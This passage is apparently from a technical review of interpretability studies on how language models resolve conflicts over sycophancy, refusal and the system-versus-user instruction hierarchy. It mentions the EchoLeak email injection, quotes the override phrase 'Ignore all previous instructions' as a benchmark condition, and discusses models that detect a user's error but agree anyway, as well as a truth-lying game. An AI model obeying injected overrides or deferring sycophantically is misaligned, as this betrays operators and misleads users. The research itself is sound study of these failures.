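The rest of that sweep is good evidence for a late decision. Where the model had obeyed, patching after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, which is the full effect by construction. Patching after layer 25 raised it by at most 0.07. So even when the state through layer 25 was computed without the ban, the last two layers suppressed most of the forbidden word's probability. By contrast, in Llama under pressure from other agents, a patch at layer 18 of 32 already recovered nearly the full effect. Conflicts over a banned word and over pressure to give a wrong answer may be resolved at different depths, though the models differ too.

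The measured depth can also depend on whether a patch restores components or damages them. Suppose a refusal needs a harm signal from layer 8 and another signal from layer 14, and layer 15 combines them. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an AND gate. Restoring components one at a time finds only layer 15, while damaging them also finds layers 8 and 14. If either signal were enough on its own (an OR gate), restoring one would bring back the refusal, but damaging one would have no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. That would be wrong for an AND gate, because restoring layer 8 or layer 14 alone leaves the output unchanged even though the refusal needs both.

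Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of outcome measure and of corrupted prompt can change which components a study finds. Probabilities can be especially misleading because they exaggerate changes when the competing answers are about equally likely. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −4 to 0 raises the correct answer's probability from 2% to 50%, while raising it from +4 to +8 adds less than two percentage points. A steady change in logit difference across layers can therefore look like a sudden switch. Kumarappan and Mujoo's sweep in Llama uses probabilities, so some of its steep rise between layers 14 and 18 may come from the probability scale.

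Reblitz-Richardson describes a false finding caused by patching too late. He tested whether adding harmful content to a request moves the refusal signal more than removing it does. At layer 16, his measure of this asymmetry was +0.82 in Llama and −0.20 in OLMo, which suggested that Llama's refusals lock in place and OLMo's do not. But Llama has already committed to its decision by layer 16, while OLMo has not. At layer 12, before either model commits, the figures were −0.28 and −0.54, and the gap between the models shrank from 1.03 to 0.26.

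### When other parts make up for a removed one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating a layer can badly understate its role. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct contribution to the answer's logit, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total drop in that logit.

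For most prompts and layers, the total loss from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. When the researchers disabled the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families when they removed single heads. The compensation was incomplete, and so noisy that it sometimes exceeded the original effect.

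Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that, contrary to the usual view, no backup switches on when a model's main component fails. They asked four models, including Llama 3 8B, whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the verdict, then weakened and reversed the signal there in steps. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. A backup would not have responded until the signal fell below some level.

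Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts 70% of what the head adds, so together they add 3. Attribution gives the head a contribution of 10, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 3 because the MLP no longer subtracts 7. The MLP seems to compensate for the loss, even though it is still following the same rule.

Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose outputs correspond to words related to truth or falsehood, so their counts don't show how common compensating components are in general. They also point out that earlier studies looked for compensation with logit attribution, which is less reliable in layers farther from the output. That could explain why all the known compensating components were in late layers.

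Either mechanism can mislead someone trying to find the layer where a decision is made. In the ten-layer network, suppose layer 4 writes the flag whenever the prompt contains the remark and the flag is missing. Ablating layer 3 then leaves the final difference at −4, because layer 4 supplies the flag. Patching the whole vector after layer 3 fails for the same reason, and the first successful patch comes after layer 4. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a layer took no part. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly relaxed about this, because compensation is usually incomplete and even 30% of a large effect is visible. The remaining effect may be smaller in the larger models where several heads share a function.

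### Depth at which token?

So far the patches in the ten-layer network have been at the final token, where they have an effect only from layer 3 onwards. If the researcher patches the remark's own tokens instead, the patch has full effect after layers 1 and 2 and none from layer 3 onwards, because by then the final token has its own copy of the information. Both results are correct, and they give different depths because the patches are at different positions.

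Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025), in *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, observed this kind of handover in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They used prompts containing the claims that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Berlin, followed by "Now I will give the correct answer" and, at the end, "The capital of France is". In the corrupted version, "correct" becomes "incorrect". They restored the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time, at each token position, and measured the change in the logit difference between Paris and Berlin.

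Restoring the word "correct" had a strong effect in layers 2 to 9, and restoring the final token had a pronounced effect in layers 6 to 15. Naranjo Coronel and colleagues caution that restoring the word early probably just repairs the prompt before the network has processed it, and that restoring the final token late may just copy the answer. The overlap in layers 6 to 9, at relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.55, is the most informative because information about the instruction seems to be moving to the final token there. The evidence is thin, covering only two facts in two orders each, and the effects were stronger when the false statement came first.

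A model can represent the same decision in two forms at two positions. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on four-option questions in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. At the line break after the last option, the probes could identify the winning option in the middle layers. At the tokens where the answer begins, they could do so only in late layers. Shuffling the letters without moving the option texts showed that the line break encoded which option had won, while the answer position encoded which letter to print. A lens at the answer position would therefore place the choice in the late layers, although the model had already made it in the middle layers several tokens earlier.

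### The least that would date a decision

Four measurements on the same prompts would be enough to separate registration, commitment and output writing, if researchers express the measurements as logit differences and choose prompts on which the outcome can still shift in either direction.

1. Patch the whole running vector after every layer, once at the tokens that carry the opinion or instruction and once at the final prompt token. The layers where the effect passes from one position to the other date registration.
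2. At the final token, restore or remove only one side's signal, again after every layer and in both directions. Commitment lies where this stops changing the answer.
3. Track the answer with a lens, after checking on prompts without any conflict from which layer the lens agrees with the model. Within that range, the split between the curves dates output writing.
4. Ablate the components that the patches point to, singly and together, and repeat the ablations with later components held at their normal outputs. A large difference between the two results reveals compensation.

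The label-swapped control belongs with the first of these, to show that a patch does more than copy a letter. In the ten-layer network, the procedure places registration at layer 3 and both commitment and output writing at layer 6.

The second measurement is the hardest, because the researcher must already know which part of the vector carries the signal. For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson's removal of harmful content at layers 8 to 16 comes close to this measurement. For sycophancy, researchers could use the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues identified to isolate the signal, then remove it at one depth after another.

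## System instructions against user instructions: is the signal that can be read early the decision?

Researchers have studied conflicts between system and user instructions mainly with linear probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe's ability to predict which instruction the model will follow levels off near layer 10 of 32, slightly before the depth at which a user's opinion begins to affect the same model's answers. If the probe detects the decision, Llama resolves these conflicts by about layer 10. But the probe could be detecting something simpler, such as which two instructions the prompt contains.

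### The hierarchy and how far models obey it

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a prompt. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, rank the system prompt above the user, the user above the earlier conversation, and all three above tool outputs such as emails or web pages. A model should then follow

active instructions = all instructions in the prompt − those that conflict with a higher-ranked one

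A user's request therefore stands unless it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Security is a major reason for this rule. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email overrode a system's instructions and extracted confidential files without anyone clicking anything.

Wallace and colleagues (2024) generated synthetic prompts with conflicting instructions and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked one, which also made it more resistant to injected instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) showed that models often ignore the ranking and sometimes fall back on built-in preferences, such as for longer answers. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) stresses that paper's finding that models may disregard a system prompt but still defer to a constraint when the prompt attributes it to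 a chief executive or to a majority of professionals.

Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case. It follows the system prompt in only 6.8% of the simplest conflicts on the Control Illusion test, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as *Who is In Charge?*. In a second version of the prompts, adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised the figure only from 6.6% to 10.8%.

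Newer models do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and the user's instructions in 69.6% of conflicts with tool outputs. Among the configurations with detailed results, the rate of following the system prompt over the user ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

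The studies of model internals have mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, which usually fails to prioritize system instructions over user instructions. A model that follows its system prompt 98% of the time might resolve the conflict at a different depth.

A model may be able to detect a conflict between instructions even when it fails to obey the higher-priority one. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt that allowed only English, then had the user ask for French after one to eight unrelated exchanges. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one exchange to zero after eight. When asked whether the last message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model answered almost perfectly at every length. Because the question changes the prompt, this shows that the model can detect the conflict when asked, but not that it did so in the runs where it replied in French.

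### The signal near layer 10

Zeng expanded the Control Illusion benchmark to 120,000 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical prompt, the system requires at least ten sentences, while the user asks for an explanation of Star Wars' popularity in fewer than five. Comparison prompts put both constraints in the user's message and attach a social cue to each, such as a chief executive and an intern, or the journal *Nature* and a personal blog. Zeng labelled each reply by whether it followed the primary constraint (the system's or the more authoritative one), the secondary constraint or neither, then used probes to predict the label from activations at the final prompt token.

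The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUC exceeded 0.89 for every type of conflict. It rose steeply with depth and levelled off around layer 10. System–user conflicts reached higher AUCs than social ones, and did so at earlier layers.

These AUCs are less impressive than they look because Zeng pooled the three labels into a single AUC, which rewards a classifier for knowing which label is common. Suppose a model follows the user in 80% of cases, the system in 10% and neither in 10%. A classifier that ignores the activations and assigns every prompt those three probabilities gets a pooled AUC of 0.85. With a more even split of 50%, 35% and 15%, it gets 0.68. Llama rarely follows the system prompt, so its labels are probably more lopsided for system–user conflicts, and this alone could give those conflicts a higher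 score. The shape of the curve is better evidence because the label frequencies are the same at every layer. It shows that some information that helps predict the outcome reaches the final token by about layer 10.

Zeng also compared the directions the probes learned. The directions for the three kinds of social conflict resembled one another, while the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to all of them. Zeng concludes that the network represents the two kinds of conflict in separate subspaces.

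The next analysis used logit attribution to ask how much the tokens of each constraint contribute to the first word of the reply. Zeng expressed the result as a share:

share of the system's constraint = system's contribution / (system's contribution + user's contribution)

In 25.61% of system–user prompts, one constraint raised the predicted word's logit and the other lowered it. This happened in only 16.42% of prompts where the cue was majority against minority opinion. Two instructions can push a logit in opposite directions without any component detecting the conflict, so this result doesn't establish what Zeng calls conflict detection. The contributions are also summed over all heads and layers, so they don't show which layers are involved.

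The shares are harder to trust as a measure of which side wins. Suppose the system's tokens lower the predicted word's logit by 3 and the user's tokens raise it by 1, for a total of −2. The system's share is then −3 / −2 = 1.5 and the user's is 1 / −2 = −0.5, so the system appears to dominate even though the network produced the word that the system's tokens opposed. This problem does not affect the 25.61% figure, because dividing both contributions by the same total leaves opposite signs opposite. It does affect Zeng's finding that the system's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.52% of prompts, compared with 71.01% for the majority's share in the social conflicts.

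Finally, Zeng tried to transfer some of the obedience that social cues produce. The steering vector was the average MLP output at layer 12 over majority-opinion prompts minus the average over system–user prompts. In one example, a question about China's capital, the system instruction called for fewer than five words and the user instruction for at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer, as the system instruction required. When Zeng swapped the two length requirements, steering still shortened the answer, which now favoured the user instruction.

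In another pair of prompts, one instruction required the word "like" at least ten times and the other required it fewer than twice. Steering produced 20 uses when the system instruction required many, and 339, mostly in a loop of "I's like a genius", when it required few.

Zeng interprets the vector as strengthening instruction-following whichever role gives the instruction. The examples fit a simpler explanation at least as well, in which the vector pushes the model towards certain kinds of text, such as short or repetitive text, that the system or user instruction sometimes happens to request. A random vector of the same length also shortened some answers. And the steering vector came from the difference between two kinds of prompt, not between runs where the model followed the system instruction and runs where it followed the user's, so there was little reason to expect it to favour the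 system.

### Eight models under the same conflicts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues built a benchmark that separates the effect of the system role from the effect of the instructions themselves. It has 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON versus plain English or past versus present tense, and a program checks which constraint a reply satisfies. Each constraint in a pair appears in the system prompt in turn. With 50 tasks and five wordings each for the system and user instructions, the benchmark has 114,800 prompts per model, including controls.

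When only one constraint was present, all eight models followed it more than 94% of the time. In conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.96. To find out how much of this is due to the system role, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put the same two constraints into a single user message and calculated

System Authority Delta = rate of following the system's constraint − rate of following the same constraint when it comes first in one user message

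Three models had a clearly positive delta: Gemma 4 31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19). Llama 3.1 8B (−0.29), Llama 3.3 70B (−0.26) and Qwen2.5 7B (−0.15) had a negative delta, meaning they follow a constraint less often when it is in the system prompt than when it is in the user's message. The remaining two were close to zero. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate system role in its chat format, which simply joins the system text to the user's message, so its delta of +0.02 is expected.

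Moving a constraint into the system prompt also moves it farther from the task and puts formatting tokens between the two. The delta measures the combined effect of these changes, so a negative delta may not mean that the model gives system prompts low authority.

The wording of the user's demand and the wording of the system prompt had opposite patterns of effects across models. When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", compliance fell to 0.02 or less in both Llama models but did not collapse in the three models with a positive delta. Stating in the system prompt that the system configuration was locked raised compliance by 0.27 in gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

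### How much the prompt alone predicts

For Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three kinds of probe at the final prompt token to predict whether the system or the user instruction would win. The simplest uses the average activation when the system wins minus the average when the user wins. The second, the mass-mean probe, adjusts that difference by giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot whichever side wins. The third is logistic regression, which fits the weights directly. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 0.5.

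| Predictor | Best layer (relative depth) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 14 (0.44) | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 (0.63) | 0.92 |
| Mass-mean | 26 (0.81) | 0.97 |
| Classifier that sees only features of the prompt | none | 0.80 |

The first three rows share the same model, token position and target outcome. Locating the decision by peak accuracy would place it in the middle of the network for two of the probes and in the late layers for the third.

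The classifier in the last row matters even more for the question of an early decision. It predicts the winning constraint 80% of the time using only the pair of constraints in the prompt, their wording and which one is in the system prompt, without any of the network's activations. The probe with the earliest peak is only one percentage point more accurate. The mass-mean probe is 17 points more accurate, but only near the end of the network.

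Even those 17 points may overstate what the activations add. The prompt classifier gives each feature a separate weight, so it cannot learn that the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a model might always answer in English if either the system or the user instruction specifies it, and always number its lists if either specifies that. In the English–Spanish pair, the model would follow the system instruction when it specifies English. In the pair of bulleted and numbered lists, it would follow the system instruction when it specifies numbers. The outcome depends on both the pair and which instruction is assigned to which role. Neither predicts the outcome alone, so the classifier would do no better than chance. A probe could predict every outcome by using both facts together, even if the network had not weighed the system instruction against the user instruction.

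The checks on Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b suggest that something like this happens. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes at the last token of the system message and report that accuracy stayed high when they trained and tested at the same position. Because a token can draw only on the text before it, the network had not yet processed the user's message at that point. The probes could therefore detect the system's constraint and wording, but not how the conflict was resolved. In a benchmark of fixed pairs, the system's constraint also implies the user's.

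Probes also transferred poorly between categories of constraint. Probes trained on one category averaged 0.50 on the others in Qwen2.5 and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b. A general signal that the system instruction prevails should have transferred better. Even within a single category, the averages were only 0.68 and 0.65, far below the peaks of 0.95 and 0.93 for all constraints together. Smaller training sets could explain part of that drop, but it would also be expected if much of the pooled probes' success came from telling the constraints apart.

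Accuracy peaks after the final prompt token in both models, at the last token of the reply in Qwen2.5 and at the first in gpt-oss-20b. They therefore give weaker support than the headline accuracies suggest for the claim that the winning instruction can be read best before the reply starts.

The probes are still useful, because Llama's activations probably contain more information about the outcome than the prompt's features do, at least in the upper half of the network. But being able to read the outcome at layer 10 does not show that it is decided there. Zeng reports no classifier that uses the prompt alone, and the type of constraint may predict the outcome in Zeng's prompts too.

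There is a related reason to be cautious about Zeng's finding of separate subspaces. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that their three probes had average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30, although all three predict the same outcome on the same prompts. Low similarity between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things. However, Zeng trained every probe with the same method, and the social probes were similar to one another, so the contrast with system–user conflicts is probably at least partly real.

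### What steering at layer 12 adds

To test whether later layers use what the probes read, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on four of the 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They discarded incoherent replies before counting. This was necessary because in one setting 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops that could still pass a check.

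Without steering, the model followed the system instruction over the user's in 13.2% of coherent replies. The best steering direction was the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict. Adding it at layer 12 with a strength of 7 raised the share to 53.0%. At a strength of 5, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%. The mass-mean direction, which separated the two outcomes best at that layer, never exceeded 15.6%.

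A small example with invented numbers shows how the best separator can be a poor lever. Suppose the two outcomes differ by 4 along one axis, where activations have a variance of 16, and by 1 along another, where the variance is 0.25. The mass-mean probe divides each difference by its variance:

weights = (4 / 16, 1 / 0.25) = (0.25, 4)

The probe relies almost entirely on the second axis, where the outcomes overlap less. If later layers respond to the first axis, a push of length 7 along the probe's direction moves the activation by only 0.44 on the axis that affects them, while a push of the same length along the difference between the outcomes' averages would move it by 6.8. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not include the difference of averages in their steering comparison, though Arditi and colleagues had used this kind of direction to control refusal.

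The rise to 0.530 is uneven. Each conflict has two versions, depending on which constraint is in the system prompt. Six of the eight versions exceeded 0.65, while two stayed near zero. Steering made the model obey a system prompt that asked for plain English, but not one that asked for JSON. It also worked when the system prompt asked for the present tense, but not when it asked for the past. In these two conflicts, the direction could just favour plain prose in the present tense, much as Zeng's vector seemed to favour short answers. The tense result is also weakened by the scoring program, which counted the absence of past-tense verbs as present tense. The program counted one reply as obeying the system prompt even though it avoided the past tense only by using the future, telling a user who wanted tips on saving money that none would work.

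The conflicts over lists and greetings provide better evidence, because the same direction moved replies towards the system instruction in both versions. A preference for one format therefore cannot explain the result. In these conflicts at least, layer 12 seems to carry a signal about whose instruction to follow, or something close to it, that later layers use.

This result gives only a lower bound on the layer at which the decision becomes final. If steering at layer 12 can reverse the outcome, the decision was not final by then. This does not show that the model normally makes the choice at layer 12, just as adding a refusal direction at one layer does not show that refusals begin there. The steering also continued while the model wrote, so some of its effect may come from changing the reply word by word rather than from changing a choice made beforehand. Comparing the same intervention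 at, say, layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 would provide much better evidence about depth, especially if it acted only at the final prompt token.

### Attention to the system prompt

If a model follows the user because it barely attends to the system prompt, its attention weights should show this. Zeng and colleagues present one such case. The reply begins with the French word "Je", as the user wanted, and attention concentrates on the user's instruction, especially in later layers.

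Averages over many prompts look different. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, trained Qwen3 1.7B to treat compliance with the system prompt as a constraint to satisfy before serving the user. On conflicting prompts, its average score for system compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but the share of attention on the system prompt just before the reply rose only from 0.822 to 0.827. Those shares cover selected heads that look far back in the prompt, which favours the system prompt, and half of the data contained no conflict. Still, even before this training, most of these heads' attention went to the system prompt, and the model often disobeyed it. *HIPO* also warns that attention weights do not prove cause.

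An attention head's effect depends on what it copies as well as which tokens it attends to. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zeng and colleagues edited only the heads where the user's constraint had contributed more to the first word than the system's had. They strengthened the vectors copied from the system's constraint and weakened those copied from the user's, and compliance with the system's constraint rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. The same edit in all the other heads left compliance at 5.4%. The chosen heads write the user's preference most directly into the output, but Zeng and colleagues edited them at every depth together, so the experiment does not show which layers were decisive.

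In *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared attention patterns on matched prompts with and without a conflict and selected the heads whose patterns changed most. These heads cluster around layers 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 19 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The relative depths are 0.56 to 0.69 and 0.68 to 0.82, so the range in Qwen2.5 is late, although the paper calls both ranges middle layers. Because adding a conflict also changes a prompt's words, some heads may be responding to the wording rather than the conflict. Wan and colleagues then trained only the layers with the most selected heads, which improved the behaviour of multi-agent systems. This shows that changing those layers can help, but it doesn't show that models normally resolve the conflict there.

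In Llama 3.1 8B, the conflict becomes readable at layer 10, steering can reverse it at layer 12, heads redirect their attention at layers 18 to 22, and the outcome is clearest at layer 26. These four figures don't establish a sequence, because they come from three sets of prompts and from methods that would give different layers even for a single decision. The order is still plausible, and it resembles the order of registration and output writing in sycophancy.

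Naranjo Coronel and colleagues came closest to a direct test with a patching sweep that followed the influence of a single word to the final token. The same procedure would suit the conflict over lists, with the sweep following the system instruction to use bullets or numbers. If restoring that instruction at the final token at layer 20 still changed the reply, the signal near layer 10 could not be the decision.

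## Whether the overruled answer is erased or still present

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether a correct answer remains in a model's activations after the model gives it up under pressure. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that a wrong hint from a senior doctor erases the correct answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register a user's error but still agree with the user.

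### A wrong hint from a doctor

Joswin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After the options they added a line such as "Hint: A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. Other versions attributed the same wrong letter to a chief resident, a third-year medical student or a first-year student. The physician's hint lowered accuracy from about 60% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B, and less senior people had less effect. (The researchers also describe these figures as covering only questions that the models answer correctly without a hint, which does not fit a starting accuracy of 60%.)

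They then used the logit lens to find the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. This crossover comes at layer 17 of 32 in Llama (relative depth 0.53), layer 28 of 42 in Gemma (0.67) and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3 (0.81).

To test for erasure, Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct letter in runs without a hint, then applied them unchanged to runs with one. On questions where Gemma followed the physician's hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the crossover, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. On questions where Gemma did not follow it, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The results were similar for the other two models. Because a more flexible, non-linear probe failed the same way as the linear one, they conclude that the hint erases the correct answer rather than just moving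 it elsewhere in the activations.

### What the frozen probe measures

When a model answers a question correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to write, so a probe trained on such runs could learn either one. A probe that learned the letter about to be written would be right on nearly every question where the model resisted and wrong on nearly every question where it gave in, because there it writes a different letter. This is the reported pattern, so after the crossover the probes may provide little information beyond the model's answers.

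The depths fit this explanation, since Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B starts to retrieve its answer at layer 17 and Gemma 2 9B at layer 28, the same layers at which the hinted letter becomes the leading answer. Joswin and colleagues write that the activations now encode the hinted answer along the direction the probe uses to detect the correct one. That explains a score below chance, but the correct answer may still be present along another direction. The non-linear probe can't settle this either, because it too was trained only on runs without a hint.

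*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this inference can fail badly. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. At the final layer of a Gemma 2 9B model trained to play the game, the probe's AUC was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

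With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always equal. With a rival they are always opposite, so for any probe trained only on allies,

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

A score of 0.006 for the truth is therefore a score of 0.994 for the answer the model is supposed to give. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. In another test, two probes identified the bit perfectly in conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals, so good performance on truthful runs evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe measures truth.

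A frozen probe can also fail for reasons other than erasure. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe trained on plain text fell to chance in layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B when the statements appeared in chat format, though it still worked at layer 56. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed a frozen correctness probe through conversations with Qwen2.5 7B. The probe's score rose both when the model switched to the correct answer and when it kept a wrong one. On four other models, this pattern did not hold for new questions.

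The model in Jayabahu's game has to use the bit to tell a rival its opposite, but a sycophantic model can write (B) because a physician favours it without working out that the answer is (C). The game therefore shows that a frozen probe can miss an answer that is still present, but it doesn't show that the answer survives sycophancy.

In a closer comparison, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. Some of Bob's errors follow rules that do not use the correct answer, such as judging that two sentences contradict each other whenever the second contains a word like "not". On difficult questions, probes trained on Bob's prompts still recovered the correct answer from the final layer with an AUC of 0.862, compared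 with 0.867 for Alice's. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on runs with wrong outputs identified the correct value from the final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The correct answer can therefore still be recoverable from the final layer when the model makes an error that does not depend on it, though neither result involves social pressure.

### What the hint cannot erase

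In the medical prompts, the hint comes after the question and the options, so it can't change the running vectors at those tokens, and whatever the model computed there about the correct answer must still be present. That may include the winning option itself, which Wong and colleagues could read just after the last option in Qwen3 8B.

Erasure can therefore occur only at later positions, such as the final prompt token. Even there, the correct answer may never have been present, because answer-selecting heads that attend to the hinted option would copy that option instead.

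Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the hint's effect. For each question, they took the final token's vector at the crossover layer with the physician's hint, subtracted the vector without it, and added the difference to the run without a hint. This changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. The arithmetic shows what the experiment did:

unhinted vector + (hinted vector − unhinted vector) = hinted vector

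The experiment used an ordinary patch of the whole vector. It showed that by the crossover the final token usually holds enough information to produce the hinted answer, but it didn't show whether the correct answer was erased, overruled or never retrieved.

The average of these differences over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues infer that the authority signal depends on the content of each question. A simpler explanation is that one question's vector pushes from C to B and another's from B to A, so much of the effect cancels in the average. Averaging only over questions with the same correct letter and the same hinted letter would be a fairer test.

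The written reasoning suggests that the facts can remain correct even when the answer changes. When asked to reason step by step about a diabetic who had missed his insulin, Gemma derived the same correct urine values with and without the hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted them. In another case, Qwen3 changed its diagnosis to fit the hint by attributing a caramel-like smell to the wrong disease. Joswin and colleagues picked these cases because they are easy to follow, so the cases don't show how common either pattern is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes reasoning models that reach the correct answer, often over hundreds of tokens, and then explicitly give in to a hint.

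### Why seniority mattered this time

Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference to sycophancy. Joswin and colleagues point to prompt order, since the earlier study put the claim before the question and theirs puts it after. The order could plausibly matter because a hint at the end places the job title and the recommended letter in one short sentence near the final token, where attention heads can pick up both together. A claim at the start can influence how the network processes the options, but the credentials are much farther from the point where it answers.

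The studies differ in their credentials as well as in order. Wang and colleagues described levels of skill, often in a field unrelated to the question, while the medical study used recognised professional ranks in the relevant field. The medical study also attributed the opinion to a third person, but this is unlikely to explain the stronger effect, because third-person opinions had less influence in Wang and colleagues' tests. Testing both sets of credentials in both orders would show how much of the disagreement comes from order.

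### A signal that the user is wrong

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model still represents the truth when its output doesn't reflect it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), eight models that corrected errors in isolation often left them uncorrected during a routine task, with suppression rates from 19.3% to 89.6%. These models can recognise the errors, but may not have done so in the runs where they didn't correct them.

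Pandey looked inside twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for signs that they recognize wrong answers. In the sycophancy prompts, the user gives a wrong or correct answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true, with no opinion from the user. For each task, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between the correct and incorrect versions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads for one task were also top heads for the other, with a median of 67%.

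"Know" in the paper's title means that a signal separating true from false claims can be read from the activations. Pandey makes no claim about awareness or intent. The signal may not track truth itself, since truth probes can track how coherent or likely a statement is, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges.

Gemma 2 2B has 13 of these shared heads. Setting their outputs to zero raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But if the model judges statements about as well without them, other components must also carry information about what is false. The heads may connect that information to disagreement with the user.

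Other models complicate this account. Qwen3 8B scored 50% on the true-or-false questions both before and after the intervention, the level expected from guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Silencing its shared heads also lowered sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the earlier effect. The heads influence agreement in both models, but they do not always reduce it.

Gemma's signal is also weak evidence that the model detects an error and then agrees anyway, because Gemma disagreed with most wrong opinions and an average over all its runs mainly reflects those cases. Qwen3 is more informative because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the held-out set. A probe trained to separate Qwen3's wrong-opinion prompts from its correct-opinion prompts also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUC of 0.85, so the signal was evidently present even though the model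 agreed.

This doesn't directly contradict the medical study, because Pandey's signal marks a claim as false, while Joswin and colleagues looked for the identity of the correct option. A model could represent that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without representing "Canberra" at the same position.

### Retraining and larger models

Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training. Its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model, yet the two tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, down from 57. Removing the sycophancy direction raised the rate by 27 points to 30.5% in the new model, and by 10.5 points to 49.5% in the old one. Pandey takes the larger increase as evidence that the signal became more accessible, though the new model's final rate was still lower.

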